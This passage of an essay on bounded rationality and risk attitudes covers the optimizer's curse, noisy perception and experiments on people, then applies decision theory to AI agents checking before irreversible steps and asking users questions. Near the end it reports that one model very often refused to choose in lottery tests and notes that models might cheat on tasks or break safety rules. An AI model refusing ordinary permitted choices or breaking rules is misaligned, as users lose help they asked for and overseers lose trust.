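In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that with hidden states and no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always determine whether some plan reaches a given expected utility. This is consistent with the convergent calculation above because, with discounting, the agent can estimate the best achievable utility as closely as it likes but may never learn whether the true value reaches an exact threshold.

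These results show that agents must approximate, but they give no reason to prefer safe options, because the future after a safe choice can be just as hard to plan. A theorem by the economist Modibo Camara suggests the opposite of kilobug's conclusion. Roughly, if a widely believed conjecture about hard problems is true, an agent facing many risks at once can obey the expected utility axioms and choose quickly only if it acts as if it divided its choices into separate groups and evaluated each group on its own. If an agent evaluates every gamble separately, its unresolved gambles give it no reason to refuse another. Camara also showed that an agent with limited computation can sometimes do better by its own standards if it uses heuristics that violate the axioms.

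### Decision trees cut short

A chess player can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so she looks a few moves ahead and judges the positions she reaches. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) extends expected utility theory to such cases. The agent cuts off the branches it can't analyse and, at each cut, estimates the expected utility that a full analysis would have found. It then works backwards as usual. It can make these estimates by simulating many random continuations and averaging their results, which chess programs have done with great success.

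In Hammond's procedure, before each decision, the agent removes the branches of its tree that its own choices or chance events have ruled out. It then uses the freed computing power to analyse the remaining branches in more detail. An unresolved gamble delays the removal of branches, because the agent has to keep those for both outcomes.

An agent that cuts its decision tree short can miss a reason for caution. Suppose a government can build a dam today for a benefit of 10 or tomorrow for a benefit of 9. There is a 30% chance that a survey due tonight will show that the untouched valley is worth 20. If the government waits, its expected benefit is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 20 = 12.3. But if its model leaves out the survey, waiting appears to be worth only 9, so it builds today. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that the value of the options an irreversible decision destroys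 should be subtracted from its benefits.

Hammond suggests that the precautionary principle, which advises against potentially harmful policies while scientists still disagree about them, may be one of many ways to allow for consequences that a model omits. He also quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection that the principle "provides no guidance at all" to governments. Hammond's argument supports caution about irreversible choices, whether or not their payoffs vary much. But leaving consequences out of a model can also hide a reason to take a risk. For example, the company with two neighbouring plots would never drill its first well if its model left out the second.

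Sometimes the missing branch is one the agent has never imagined. In Hammond's version of the *Odyssey*, earlier sailors thought they were choosing between a short route past the Sirens' island and a long detour. They took the short route and died. More computing power wouldn't have saved them, because their model didn't include the Sirens.

### What a computation is worth

I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free evidence, used the term "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility when the time and effort of thinking are counted against it. Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made this more precise by defining the value of a computation. It is the expected utility of the action the agent would choose after the computation, minus that of the action the agent would choose now, minus the utility lost by spending time on the computation.

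Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, give an example in which this cost can justify playing safe. An agent gets $1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. If the number is chosen so that both answers are equally likely, a guess is worth $0 on average, which is worse than passing. A calculation that is certain to be right is worth $999 more than passing, so the agent should do it if it costs less than $999 and pass otherwise. A faster processor could therefore make the agent stop playing safe by lowering the cost of the calculation below $999.

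However, if the number is drawn at random from those below 2^40, only about one in 27 is prime, so an agent that says "not prime" without calculating earns about $925 on average. If it still passes, the reason might be that losing $1,000 would hurt it badly, but it can't be a lack of computing power.

The effort of thinking can also favour the gamble. Suppose you can either get $5 for certain by filling in a form, which takes $2 worth of effort, or toss a coin for $8 or nothing. If your utility is linear, you should toss the coin, because it is worth $4 to you and the form is worth $3 after subtracting the effort.

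Halpern and colleagues let the agent choose between algorithms when it doesn't know how long they will take or whether their answers will be right. For example, the agent might assign a two-thirds probability to a program finishing before a deadline. The agent must also assign some probability to mathematical impossibilities, such as a composite number being prime, because otherwise it would already know every answer.

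The same approach puts a value on information that only makes a computation easier. Suppose a secret worth $1 million is locked in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits contain no information about the secret, so an ordinary value-of-information calculation gives them a value of zero. But they reduce the number of combinations the agent might have to try from about a trillion to about a million. An unbounded agent that could try every combination without using any time or resources would gain nothing from the digits.

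### Scarce computation and distrust

Ortega and colleagues propose a single formula that covers both limited computation and caution:

F = (1/b)·log E[e^(bU)].

F is the certainty equivalent in units of utility, U is the utility of an outcome, and the average uses the probabilities of the outcomes before the agent thinks. b shows how far and in which direction those probabilities can shift. A positive b describes an agent's own choice. Suppose the agent has two options, worth 0 and 10, and would be equally likely to choose either if it didn't think.

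An agent with b = 0.2 can choose by inspecting options at random until it accepts one. It always accepts the option worth 10 but accepts the other only 13.5% of the time, so it ends up with the 10 about 88% of the time, for an average of 8.81. The formula subtracts 1.64 for the information needed to move the probabilities away from one half, so F is 7.17. With more computation available, b is higher and F is closer to 10. As computation becomes scarcer, b falls towards 0 and F falls towards 5, the average of the two options, but never below it.

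A value below the average requires a negative b. For an even chance of 0 or 10, b = −0.2 gives

F = −5·log(0.5 + 0.5·e^(−2)) = 2.83.

This is what the gamble would be worth if an opponent could alter its probabilities but incurred a penalty for doing so. The opponent would raise the chance of getting 0 from 50% to 88%. Ortega and colleagues interpret a negative b as distrust of the model that supplied the probabilities. In this framework, the agent is cautious because it distrusts that model, while scarce computation alone only makes it worse at finding good options.

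For a single gamble, the formula with b = −0.2 is the certainty equivalent of a CARA agent with r = 0.2, but applied to utility instead of money. Vaniver would reply that the true utility of an agent using the formula is the curved function inside it.

Distrust might explain the Ellsberg paradox. One box contains 50 black and 50 white balls, and another contains 100 black and white balls in unknown proportions. When drawing a black ball wins $100, most people choose to draw from the first box, and they still choose it when white wins instead. No single probability of drawing black from the second box makes the first box the better choice in both bets. Leonard Savage, who developed the modern theory of expected utility with subjective probabilities, made such choices himself. Suppose an agent values money linearly, treats all 101 possible contents of the second box as equally likely, and has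 b = −0.02 for that guess. It then values a bet on either colour from the second box at about $42, and a bet on the first box at $50.

*Bounded Rationality* suggests that people may prefer known odds because this saves them the computation needed to estimate unknown ones. That might break a tie between complicated bets, but it is less convincing for the two boxes, because it takes only a moment to see that, by symmetry, either colour is equally likely in the second box. Looking inside that box might make it more attractive, but more computing power wouldn't.

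### When an agent doubts its own reasoning

An agent may also distrust its own future reasoning, like the bettor who might misread the weather forecast. Neth also considers someone who reads the evidence correctly but might give it too much weight. Ann will bet on the second toss of a coin with an unknown bias. She can bet $1 at even odds on heads or tails, make a larger bet that wins $2 or loses $10, or not bet. Before choosing, she can see the first toss for free. Whichever side it lands on, the correct probability that the second toss will match it is two thirds. A $1 bet on that side then gains a third of a dollar on average, while the larger bet loses $2 on average.

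If the first toss makes her more than 90% confident that the second will match it, she will take the larger bet. (Neth uses exactly 90%, at which the two bets look equally good to her.) If she gives this mistake a probability of ε, seeing the first toss is worth

(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε.

This is negative when ε is above one seventh, so she should then refuse to look, even if she would in fact have reasoned perfectly. Neth thinks the same worry can justify turning down medical tests, marking essays without knowing the students' names, and not checking one's investments every day. Any physical agent, including an AI, can malfunction, so Neth argues that none should be completely certain it will update correctly.

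Doubts like Ann's can reverse the usual advice about unresolved gambles. If she expects to misuse an early result, she may do better with a gamble that resolves after her next decision than with one that resolves before it. More computing power would help her only if it made her inferences more reliable.

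## Errors of estimation and what experiments on people show

Ann feared a mistake she might make later. An agent may also have already made mistakes in estimating what its options are worth. Even if these errors average out to zero across all the options, the agent tends to overestimate the one it chooses, because an option is more likely to look best if the agent has overestimated it.

### The optimizer's curse

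Suppose an agent has ten options that are all worth 0, and it estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate will, on average, expect about 1.54 and get 0. The average disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.03 with four. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

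Smith and Winkler use an option's "true value" to mean the expected value or utility that an analyst with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. A company might pay consultants $50,000 for an estimate when an exact answer would cost millions. Errors in such estimates therefore come from limited analysis, and an agent with more computing power would make smaller ones.

The curse also affects options that differ in value, as a short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) shows. Let i be the option with the highest estimate V and j the option with the highest true value μ. Then V_i is at least V_j, and μ_i is at most μ_j, so

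V_i − μ_i ≥ V_j − μ_j.

Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the errors, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the agent's disappointment, therefore averages zero or more.

The curse is weaker if one option is clearly better than the rest. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time, and its average disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this last figure from the 0.22 in the original article, after finding an error in their simulation. The curse is also weaker if the errors tend to go the same way. For example, two plans for developing an oil field may rely on the same estimate of how much oil it holds. If that estimate is too high, both plans look too good, and the mistake doesn't favour either.

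When all ten options are worth 0, the agent is disappointed but loses nothing by its choice. But suppose the tenth option is instead a sure 1, which the agent values without error. Its highest estimate for the other nine will still exceed 1 about 79% of the time, and the agent will then give up a sure 1 for something worth 0. Uncorrected errors can therefore make an agent too bold, by leading it to choose the options it understands least.

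### Pulling estimates towards the prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with what the agent believed beforehand. Suppose the true values of options of a certain kind are normally distributed around m with variance τ², and the errors of estimation have variance σ². After getting an estimate V, the agent should expect the option to be worth

m + k(V − m), where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

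Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it moves the estimate closer to m. The noisier the estimate, the smaller k is and the further the estimate moves.

For example, suppose the true values of ten options and the errors in their estimates both vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Then k is one half. The highest estimate averages 2.18, but the option it belongs to is worth only 1.09 on average, which is what the agent would expect after halving the estimate. The correction removes the curse because the corrected value is the option's average true value given all the agent's evidence. Picking the option with the highest corrected value adds no evidence, so it gives the agent no reason to expect less.

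Shrinkage leaves the order of the options unchanged if they share the same prior and all the estimates are equally noisy. But it can change the order if the agent knows some options better than others. Suppose similar options are worth 4 on average, with a variance of 9. The corrected values are as follows.

| Original estimate | Well-known option (error variance 1) | Little-known option (error variance 9) |
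|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 2 |

If both options have an estimated value of 10, the agent should choose the well-known one. The little-known option would need an estimate of 14.8 to match it. An observer could easily mistake this for risk aversion. But if both estimates are 0, the agent should choose the little-known option, which an agent that simply disliked uncertainty would avoid.

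Shrinkage also differs from a dislike of variable outcomes, because it depends on errors in the estimate, not on the spread of the payoffs. A coin toss for 0 or 20 has a known average of 10, so the agent has no estimation error to correct. A sealed envelope contains one fixed sum, but if the agent's estimate of that sum is as noisy as its estimate for the little-known option in the table, an estimate of 10 should shrink to 7. An agent with linear utility should therefore prefer the coin toss, although its payoff varies more.

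Errors of estimation can still make an agent avoid gambles in particular, because a gamble is usually harder to value than a sure payment. Suppose an agent estimates that a complicated gamble is worth 6, but similar gambles are worth 4 on average and k is 0.4. It should value the gamble at 4.8 and take a sure 5 instead. If it had enough computing power to confirm that the gamble is worth 6, it should take the gamble. But if similar gambles were worth 7 on average, shrinkage would raise the estimate to 6.6.

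Ben-Haim objects that the agent may not know the prior. One answer is to estimate the prior from the options themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this kind of hierarchical analysis, as did an article the blogger co-wrote a year later. For example, if the errors have variance 1 and the estimates of many comparable options have variance 2, the true values must have a variance of about 1. This works less well when the options are few or have little in common.

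Ben-Haim describes an alternative that needs no prior. The agent sets the lowest value it would accept, then picks the option whose estimate could be most wrong without the value falling below that minimum. Suppose one option has an estimate of 10 with a typical error of 4, and another has an estimate of 8 with a typical error of 1. If the agent needs at least 6, the first estimate can be wrong by one typical error and the second by two, so the agent picks the second. If it needs at least 7.9, the first option has more room for error, so the agent picks the first. The choice therefore depends on the minimum, which the agent still has to justify.

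### Small bets and a blurred sense of number

People may shrink amounts of money in their minds without knowing it. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) suggest that people often judge a gamble by a rough sense of how large the amounts are, much as they guess the number of dots in a picture without counting. The errors in such guesses grow in proportion to the number, so 10 and 11 are about as easy to confuse as 100 and 110.

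On a logarithmic scale, the errors therefore have the same standard deviation ν for every amount. If the logarithms of the amounts a person expects to see have standard deviation σ, the best correction shrinks each one towards its typical value by the factor

β = σ²/(σ² + ν²).

Now suppose the person can choose between a sure amount C and a probability p of winning X. The correction pulls both amounts towards the same typical amount, which makes X look smaller relative to C. The person is equally likely to accept or refuse when

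X/C = (1/p)^(1/β).

If p is one half and β is 0.9, this ratio is 2.16 instead of 2. If the sure amount is $5, the prize has to be $10.80 before the person accepts the gamble half the time. Yet the person is following the best rule for maximising average wealth, given how imprecisely they perceive the amounts.

The prize must be 8% above the fair amount whether the sure payment is $5 or $50. Noisy perception can therefore explain why people refuse small bets without implying the extreme caution about large bets that concave utility implies by Rabin's theorem.

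To test the model, Khaw and colleagues gave 20 Columbia University students several hundred choices each. A student could take either a sure amount between $5.55 and $31.40 or a 58% chance of a prize one to four times as large. The researchers avoided round numbers to discourage exact arithmetic and repeated each choice several times in random order.

The students' answers varied even when the choice was the same. How often they gambled depended almost entirely on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount, as the model predicts, though the pattern differed somewhat when the sure amount was $31.40. For 19 of the 20 students, the combined evidence from fit and prediction of new choices favoured a single curve based on this ratio over separate curves for each sure amount. The noisy-perception model also fitted better than models that combined a concave utility curve for winnings with random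 errors.

Students whose choices were more random also tended to be more risk averse. Khaw and colleagues report that Garcia and colleagues found the same link in a replication, and could predict both traits from how erratically people compared numbers of dots. Several other studies found that people avoid risk more while keeping letters or numbers in memory. But Olschewski and colleagues found that a heavier mental load mainly made choices more random, and that the rise in risk aversion was small and statistically insignificant.

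This is good evidence that noise contributes to caution about small gains. It is weaker evidence about large decisions, because the experiment had few participants, modest stakes and a design that discouraged calculation. In an earlier experiment by Holt and Laury, people became more risk averse as real payments grew to hundreds of dollars, which suggests that concave utility matters more at such stakes.

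The same noise makes people seek risk when they face losses. Suppose the person with β of 0.9 must choose between a sure loss of $5 and an even chance of losing $10.40 or nothing. The larger loss typically seems only 1.93 times as large as the smaller one, so the person will usually gamble, even though the gamble loses $5.20 on average.

### The same patterns without risk

People can also be unsure how to turn a probability into a price. In 2023, the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber published experiments in which participants reported how uncertain they were about which decision was best for them. The more uncertain they were, the less their valuations of gambles varied with the probabilities. Making the problems more complex had a similar effect.

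For example, suppose someone is unsure how to value a chance of winning $25 and so moves the probability 30% of the way towards one half. A 90% chance then seems worth $19.50 instead of $22.50, and a 10% chance seems worth $5.50 instead of $2.50. The person looks risk-averse in the first case and risk-seeking in the second. If the $25 is a loss instead of a gain, the attitudes reverse. Psychologists call this combination the fourfold pattern, and many economists have explained it as a special way of weighting probabilities.

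Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether the pattern appears without risk. Participants saw a description of 100 boxes, for example 90 that each contained $25 and 10 that were empty. In the gamble, they would receive the contents of one box drawn at random. In the gamble's "deterministic mirror", they would receive the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Both tasks require similar arithmetic, but any value other than $22.50 for the mirror is a mistake, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

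In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 gambles and their 12 mirrors. The fourfold pattern appeared about equally strongly in both. Apparent loss aversion did too, even though the relevant mirrors couldn't produce a loss. People who showed a pattern strongly in the mirrors also tended to show it strongly in the gambles. Oprea obtained similar results with easier arithmetic, a different way of eliciting values, and university participants who had more training and higher stakes. All versions together had 673 participants. Oprea concluded that these patterns are largely mistakes caused by complexity and are weak evidence about tastes for risk.

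In a comment under the same title, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and attributed the result to a confusing design. They found that the match between gambles and mirrors came from the 75% of participants who made errors on the comprehension questions. These people chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in previous studies.

This objection is serious, because someone who mistook a mirror for a gamble would value both alike even if the arithmetic were easy. But the reanalysis leaves out everyone who made an error, including many of the people most likely to find the sums hard, so it doesn't show that complexity has no effect on them. The experiment shows that confusion can produce choices that look like a taste for risk or safety, but not how much of people's behaviour towards real gambles comes from confusion.

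### Learning to spend a new income

Even someone who values a gamble correctly may spend its payoff badly. In *Learning to Reoptimize Consumption at New Income Levels*, Brunnermeier (2004) models a person who has learned how to spend her usual income but makes mistakes at any other level. She might forget that her income has fallen and buy her usual amount of the first goods she comes to, leaving too little for the rest.

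Suppose she buys two goods, and her utility is the sum of the square roots of what she spends on each. Her usual income is 50, which she splits equally for a utility of 10. She is offered an even chance of 32 or 72 instead. If she always split her income equally, these incomes would have utilities of 8 and 12, and she would be indifferent between the gamble and a sure 50. But if she keeps spending 25 on the first good out of habit, they have utilities of 7.65 and 11.86. The average is 9.75, which is less than the 10 she gets from a sure 50, so she should refuse the gamble.

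Brunnermeier proves that mistakes of this kind make a person more risk averse at her usual income. She gets the best achievable utility at that income but less than the best achievable at nearby incomes, so her utility curve must bend at least as sharply as the ideal one there. The curves also meet at zero income, where she has nothing to misspend. So there must be a range between zero and her usual income in which her mistakes make her less risk averse.

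In the example, suppose she has to choose between a sure 25 and an even chance of 0 or 50. If she split her income equally, the sure 25 would have a utility of 7.07 and the gamble 5, so she would take the sure 25. But if she spends all 25 on the first good out of habit, the sure amount also has a utility of 5, and she is indifferent.

Brunnermeier proposes that this is why people seem cautious about their usual income but take risks after a large loss. Unlike the losses from planning around an unresolved gamble, these mistakes occur after the result is known, so they matter even if the coin lands at once. They should fade as the person learns to spend the new income. The model is theoretical, and Brunnermeier doesn't measure how large the mistakes are.

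### Cognitive ability and the design of choice lists

If mistakes cause caution, people with greater cognitive ability might be less risk averse. In 2010, the economist Thomas Dohmen and his colleagues reported such a link among about 1,000 German adults. Participants chose repeatedly between a sure amount and an even chance of €300 or nothing. The sure amount rose from €0 to €190 in steps of €10. Those who did worse on two short tests of cognitive ability tended to switch to the sure amount when it was lower.

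Random mistakes could produce the same result. A risk-neutral person switches at about €150, which is near the end of the list. Someone who switches at a random row does so at €95 on average, and so looks risk averse. If the list ran from €110 to €300, the random switcher would switch at €205 on average and look risk seeking.

In 2016, Ola Andersson and co-authors tested this explanation on a large sample of the Danish population. They varied the choices so that random answers would make people look risk averse in some tasks and risk seeking in others. People with lower cognitive ability looked more risk averse in the first kind of task and less risk averse in the second. They concluded that cognitive ability is related to how randomly people choose, not to how they feel about risk.

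This result weakens the case for a general link between ability and caution, but it doesn't explain away the findings of Khaw and colleagues. Their students made separate choices in random order, and the researchers measured caution by the prize at which a student would gamble half the time. Replacing some of a student's answers with fair coin tosses would make the choices less consistent without changing that prize.

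Both experiments show why noise can push people either toward or away from risk. Noisy agents respond too weakly to differences between options, and whether this looks like caution depends on the choices they face. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2022), Khaw and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for a gamble, and found that changing the stakes could change the sign of the risk premium. So the same kind of noise can lead people to pay too little for a gamble at some stakes and too much at others.

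## Conservative policies for AI agents that chain decisions

In most of these experiments, a mistake in one choice didn't affect the next. But an AI agent, a program usually built on a language model, carries out a task by choosing a series of actions, such as searching files, running commands and sending emails. If it misreads a file at the third step, every later step may be wrong as well.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent gets each step right with probability 0.98, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, the agent succeeds with probability 0.98^20, or about 67%. With 50 steps the figure is 36%, and with 100 steps it is 13%. To finish the 20-step task nine times out of ten, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

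Agents now attempt long tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. In May 2026, it estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Accumulating errors make long plans worth less on average, but an agent with linear utility already takes averages into account, so the errors give it a reason to check its work, not to dislike risk. Suppose each step takes a minute, and a check takes a minute and finds every mistake. If a check finds a mistake, the agent must redo all the steps since the last successful check. The 20-step task then takes about 31 minutes on average if the agent checks only at the end. Checking after every five steps cuts this to 27 minutes, but checking after every step raises it to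 41.

### Checking before an irreversible step

That calculation assumes that the agent can redo its work. Suppose instead that it is clearing a disk. Deleting one file gains 10, but there is a 20% chance that the user still needs the file, in which case the deletion also loses 40. Deleting it now is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 on average. If the agent waits, it loses 1 but learns whether the user needs the file, and deletes it only if she doesn't. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 on average. The agent waits because it can still delete the file later but can't recover it once it is deleted. Utility is linear throughout, so this caution doesn't depend on large losses hurting disproportionately.

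In 1974, the economist Claude Henry showed that planners choose irreversible projects too readily if they replace each uncertain payoff with its average. In the disk example, the average loss from deletion is 8. An agent that treated this loss as certain would expect to gain 2 by deleting the file now and only 1 by waiting, so it would delete the file.

More generally, let g be the gain from deletion, L the loss if the user needs the file, p the probability that she does, and c the cost of finding out. Checking is better than deleting at once if

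c < p(L − g).

With the numbers above, the agent should give up at most 6 units of value to check. It should also compare checking with leaving the file alone, which is worth 0. If L were 8, deletion would be worth 2 even if the user needed the file, so checking couldn't change the decision and would be worth nothing.

A backup can also remove the reason to check. Suppose the agent can restore the file before its absence does any harm, which forfeits the gain of 10 and leaves a net loss of 2. Deleting the file now is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, more than checking first. So an agent should often make a step reversible instead of deliberating at length over whether to take it.

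Checks before irreversible steps matter more when errors accumulate. If an agent concludes through a chain of ten inferences that a file is useless, and each inference is 98% reliable, there is an 18% chance that at least one is wrong. This is close to the 20% in the example, although each inference looked safe.

A general dislike of variance can lead to the opposite policy. Suppose an agent can buy a non-refundable ticket today for a guaranteed saving of 5, or wait a day at a cost of 0.5. The same ticket will still be available tomorrow, and there is a 5% chance of an offer that saves 45 instead. Waiting is worth 6.5 on average, and the agent can't end up with less than 4.5. But the variance of waiting is 76, and an agent that subtracts 2% of the variance from the average values waiting at only 4.98. That is less than 5, so the agent makes the irreversible purchase today, which has no variance.

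### When a question is worth asking

An agent can often check by asking the user. In the disk example, a reliable answer raises the expected utility from 2 to 8, so its value of information is 6. If asking takes time and attention worth 1 to the user, the agent should ask. If the user answers correctly only 90% of the time, the agent should still follow her answer, but the value of asking falls to 4.6.

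Earlier work on AI safety relied more on avoiding unfamiliar situations than on asking about them. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which an agent treats its given goal as evidence of what its designers wanted in the situations they had in mind. In a new situation, many goals fit that evidence, and the agent chooses actions that do tolerably well under all of them. This can keep a robot out of lava that its designers forgot to mention, but it can also make the robot avoid something harmless when a single question would have shown that it was safe.

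*Value of Information* (2026) proposes a rule for when a language-model agent should ask the user a question instead of acting. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might mean. For each possible question, it calculates how much it expects the answer to improve its choice, then subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise acts. The rule accounts for the stakes as well as the agent's uncertainty, so an agent that is equally unsure about a patient's illness and a shopper's favourite colour should be more willing to ask about the illness.

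To use such a rule, the agent has to predict the user's answers. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a language model writes several candidate questions, then simulates a user with each possible intention to predict their reply. The agent scores each question using these predictions, looking one question ahead.

Looking only one question ahead can make an agent ask too few questions. Suppose the agent must choose between two actions, one worth 10 and the other worth nothing, and the right one depends on whether the answers to two yes-or-no questions are the same. Either answer alone leaves both actions equally likely to be right, so each question seems worthless. The agent therefore guesses, for an expected payoff of 5. If each question reduces the payoff by 1, asking both would leave it with 8.

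An agent can also ask for approval too often. A user who is asked to approve every step may start approving everything without reading the requests. Her answers then give the agent no information, even about the step that matters. She is more likely to read the requests if the agent asks only about steps that could cause large losses or are irreversible.

### Open bets and low reserves

An agent may have to act before it learns whether an earlier step succeeded. Suppose a coding agent has made a change with a 90% chance of passing tests that take an hour. If it builds the next feature on top of the change, it gains 3 if the tests pass and loses 12 untangling the code if they fail, for an average of 1.5. If it could spend the hour on an unrelated task worth 2, it should do that instead. If the tests took only a few seconds, it should wait for the result and build on the change only if it passed.

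The agent should therefore avoid gambles that depend on one another, but it can run hundreds of unrelated tests at once. Limiting the total number of unresolved gambles would slow it down for no benefit.

An agent may also need to protect a reserve of money, time or goodwill. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study a version of the bandit problem in which agents choose repeatedly between actions with uncertain payoffs and must stop when their budget reaches zero. The agents maximise their average total payoff, and any caution or recklessness comes from having to stop at zero.

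One of their examples is an assistant whose budget is the user's satisfaction. If it runs out, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can choose between three kinds of reply.

| Reply | Effect on satisfaction | Average effect | Average for a last reply, with satisfaction at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
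| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The last column differs because the assistant can't lose more than the 10 it has, so it gives the very detailed answer, whose worst case is the lowest. If satisfaction is low but the conversation could last for many more replies, the assistant asks for more detail, because it would miss all the later gains if the user left. If satisfaction is high enough, it gives the moderate answer, which has the best average. The same agent can be reckless, cautious or neutral, depending on its reserves and how much of the task is left.

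A long-running agent therefore has good reason to build up reserves before it takes risks. But its recklessness near the end endangers the user, who may still suffer the full harm of a disastrous answer after the conversation ends. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a larger penalty for the disaster won't help, because an agent with 10 left in reserve treats a loss of 1,000 the same as a loss of 100. Its designers can instead raise the reward for the neutral outcome that only the safe reply produces, or have the agent plan for a longer future.

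The researchers also tried a similar game on five language models current in early 2025. A player starts with $1 and chooses between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that is equally likely to win or lose $10. The game ends if the player runs out of money. With three rounds and the best possible play after the first choice, a player averages $6.88 by starting with gold and $6.50 by starting with silver. With ten rounds, a player who always chooses silver ends with $11, while one who starts with gold averages about $10.

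All five models chose silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the three models that reason before they answer chose gold when they could do so at length, but silver when the researchers told them to think as little as possible. The other two models chose silver. Jarne Ornia and colleagues stress that this was an informal trial, but it illustrates how a model that thinks little can look cautious. The models that answered quickly seem to have compared the average payoffs of a single toss, $1 and $0, and overlooked that a player with $1 can't lose $10. But the models that chose silver would be better for someone who had to pay the player's debt.

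### How language models choose between lotteries

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) have since measured newer models' attitudes to risk. They offered models a choice between an even chance of 0 or 20 tokens in a game and a sure amount between 5 and 15. They asked each question 50 times and estimated the sure amount at which the model was indifferent between the two. For OpenAI's full-size models, this certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. They treat 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens.

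Mikaelson and colleagues also reworded the question, swapped the order of the options and added irrelevant sentences. These changes made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They think newer models are more stable because these models more often calculate each option's average payoff and choose the option with the higher one.

Anthropic's recent models are an exception. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and its answers varied more across repetitions and versions of the question. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and very often refused to choose. The researchers worry that models are moving towards two extremes, refusing too much or treating every choice as an arithmetic problem.

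Risk neutrality is reasonable when the payoff is tokens in a game, because nothing suggests that the twentieth token is worth less than the first. It would be a mistake if the payoff were a tenant's rent money. Mikaelson and colleagues found that many of the newest models were surprisingly insensitive to such details, including what the payoff was and whether legal constraints applied. A model can therefore calculate correctly and still give bad advice, because it has measured the payoffs in the wrong units.

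A model's attitude to risk in one kind of test might carry over to others. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that five of six models, all but Grok 4, kept nearly the same order from boldest to most cautious across three tasks. All six chose more cautiously when their estimates of the risk were higher. But neither study shows how the models behave on long tasks with real tools. Mikaelson and colleagues note that answers about lotteries may not predict whether a model will cheat on a task or break a safety rule, and they tested only even chances, not the rare disasters that matter most for safety.

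### Whose attitude to risk should count

Even if we measure an agent's attitude to risk perfectly, we still have to compare it with the user's wishes. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two people, Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner. Both like a fashionable new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one that takes reservations, and both think they have an even chance of getting a table at the new one. Nate takes the chance and Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant given only their tastes and the odds couldn't choose correctly for both.

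Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design such an assistant. It can be a proxy that copies its user's attitude to risk, or an off-the-shelf tool whose attitude the developer sets or tightly limits. Developers have a stake in the choice because a reckless agent can expose them to lawsuits, damage their reputations and make them morally responsible for harm.

The better design depends largely on who would bear the loss. If only Kate's dinner is at stake, the agent should be as cautious as she wants. If the agent might delete a colleague's files or spend a client's money, her willingness to take the risk is not enough, and the developer has good reason to set limits that she can't remove. Often the agent can also resolve the disagreement. If it can phone the new restaurant to check whether a table is free, Nate and Kate will both want it to call, and will then want the same booking.

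Copying a user's attitude to risk is hard. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider training an agent on the user's past decisions, asking her for instructions, and modeling her preferences from her choices. They warn that people's hypothetical choices don't predict their actual ones, so a short quiz about imaginary lotteries may be a poor guide to how much risk a user wants an agent to take with her savings.

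A user who knows how cautious she wants the agent to be may be able to set this directly. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) uses choices between lotteries to measure and steer a model's attitude to risk. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model whose caution the user can adjust without retraining. They use conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes, to limit rare but severely harmful text.

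Of the assistant's three replies, the moderate answer has the highest average effect on satisfaction over all outcomes. But over the worst tenth of outcomes, asking for more detail averages 1, the moderate answer −20 and the very detailed answer −45. A user who sets the assistant to consider only the worst tenth will therefore be asked for more detail. If she raises that fraction far enough towards all outcomes, the assistant will give the moderate answer instead.

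### Many tasks and many copies

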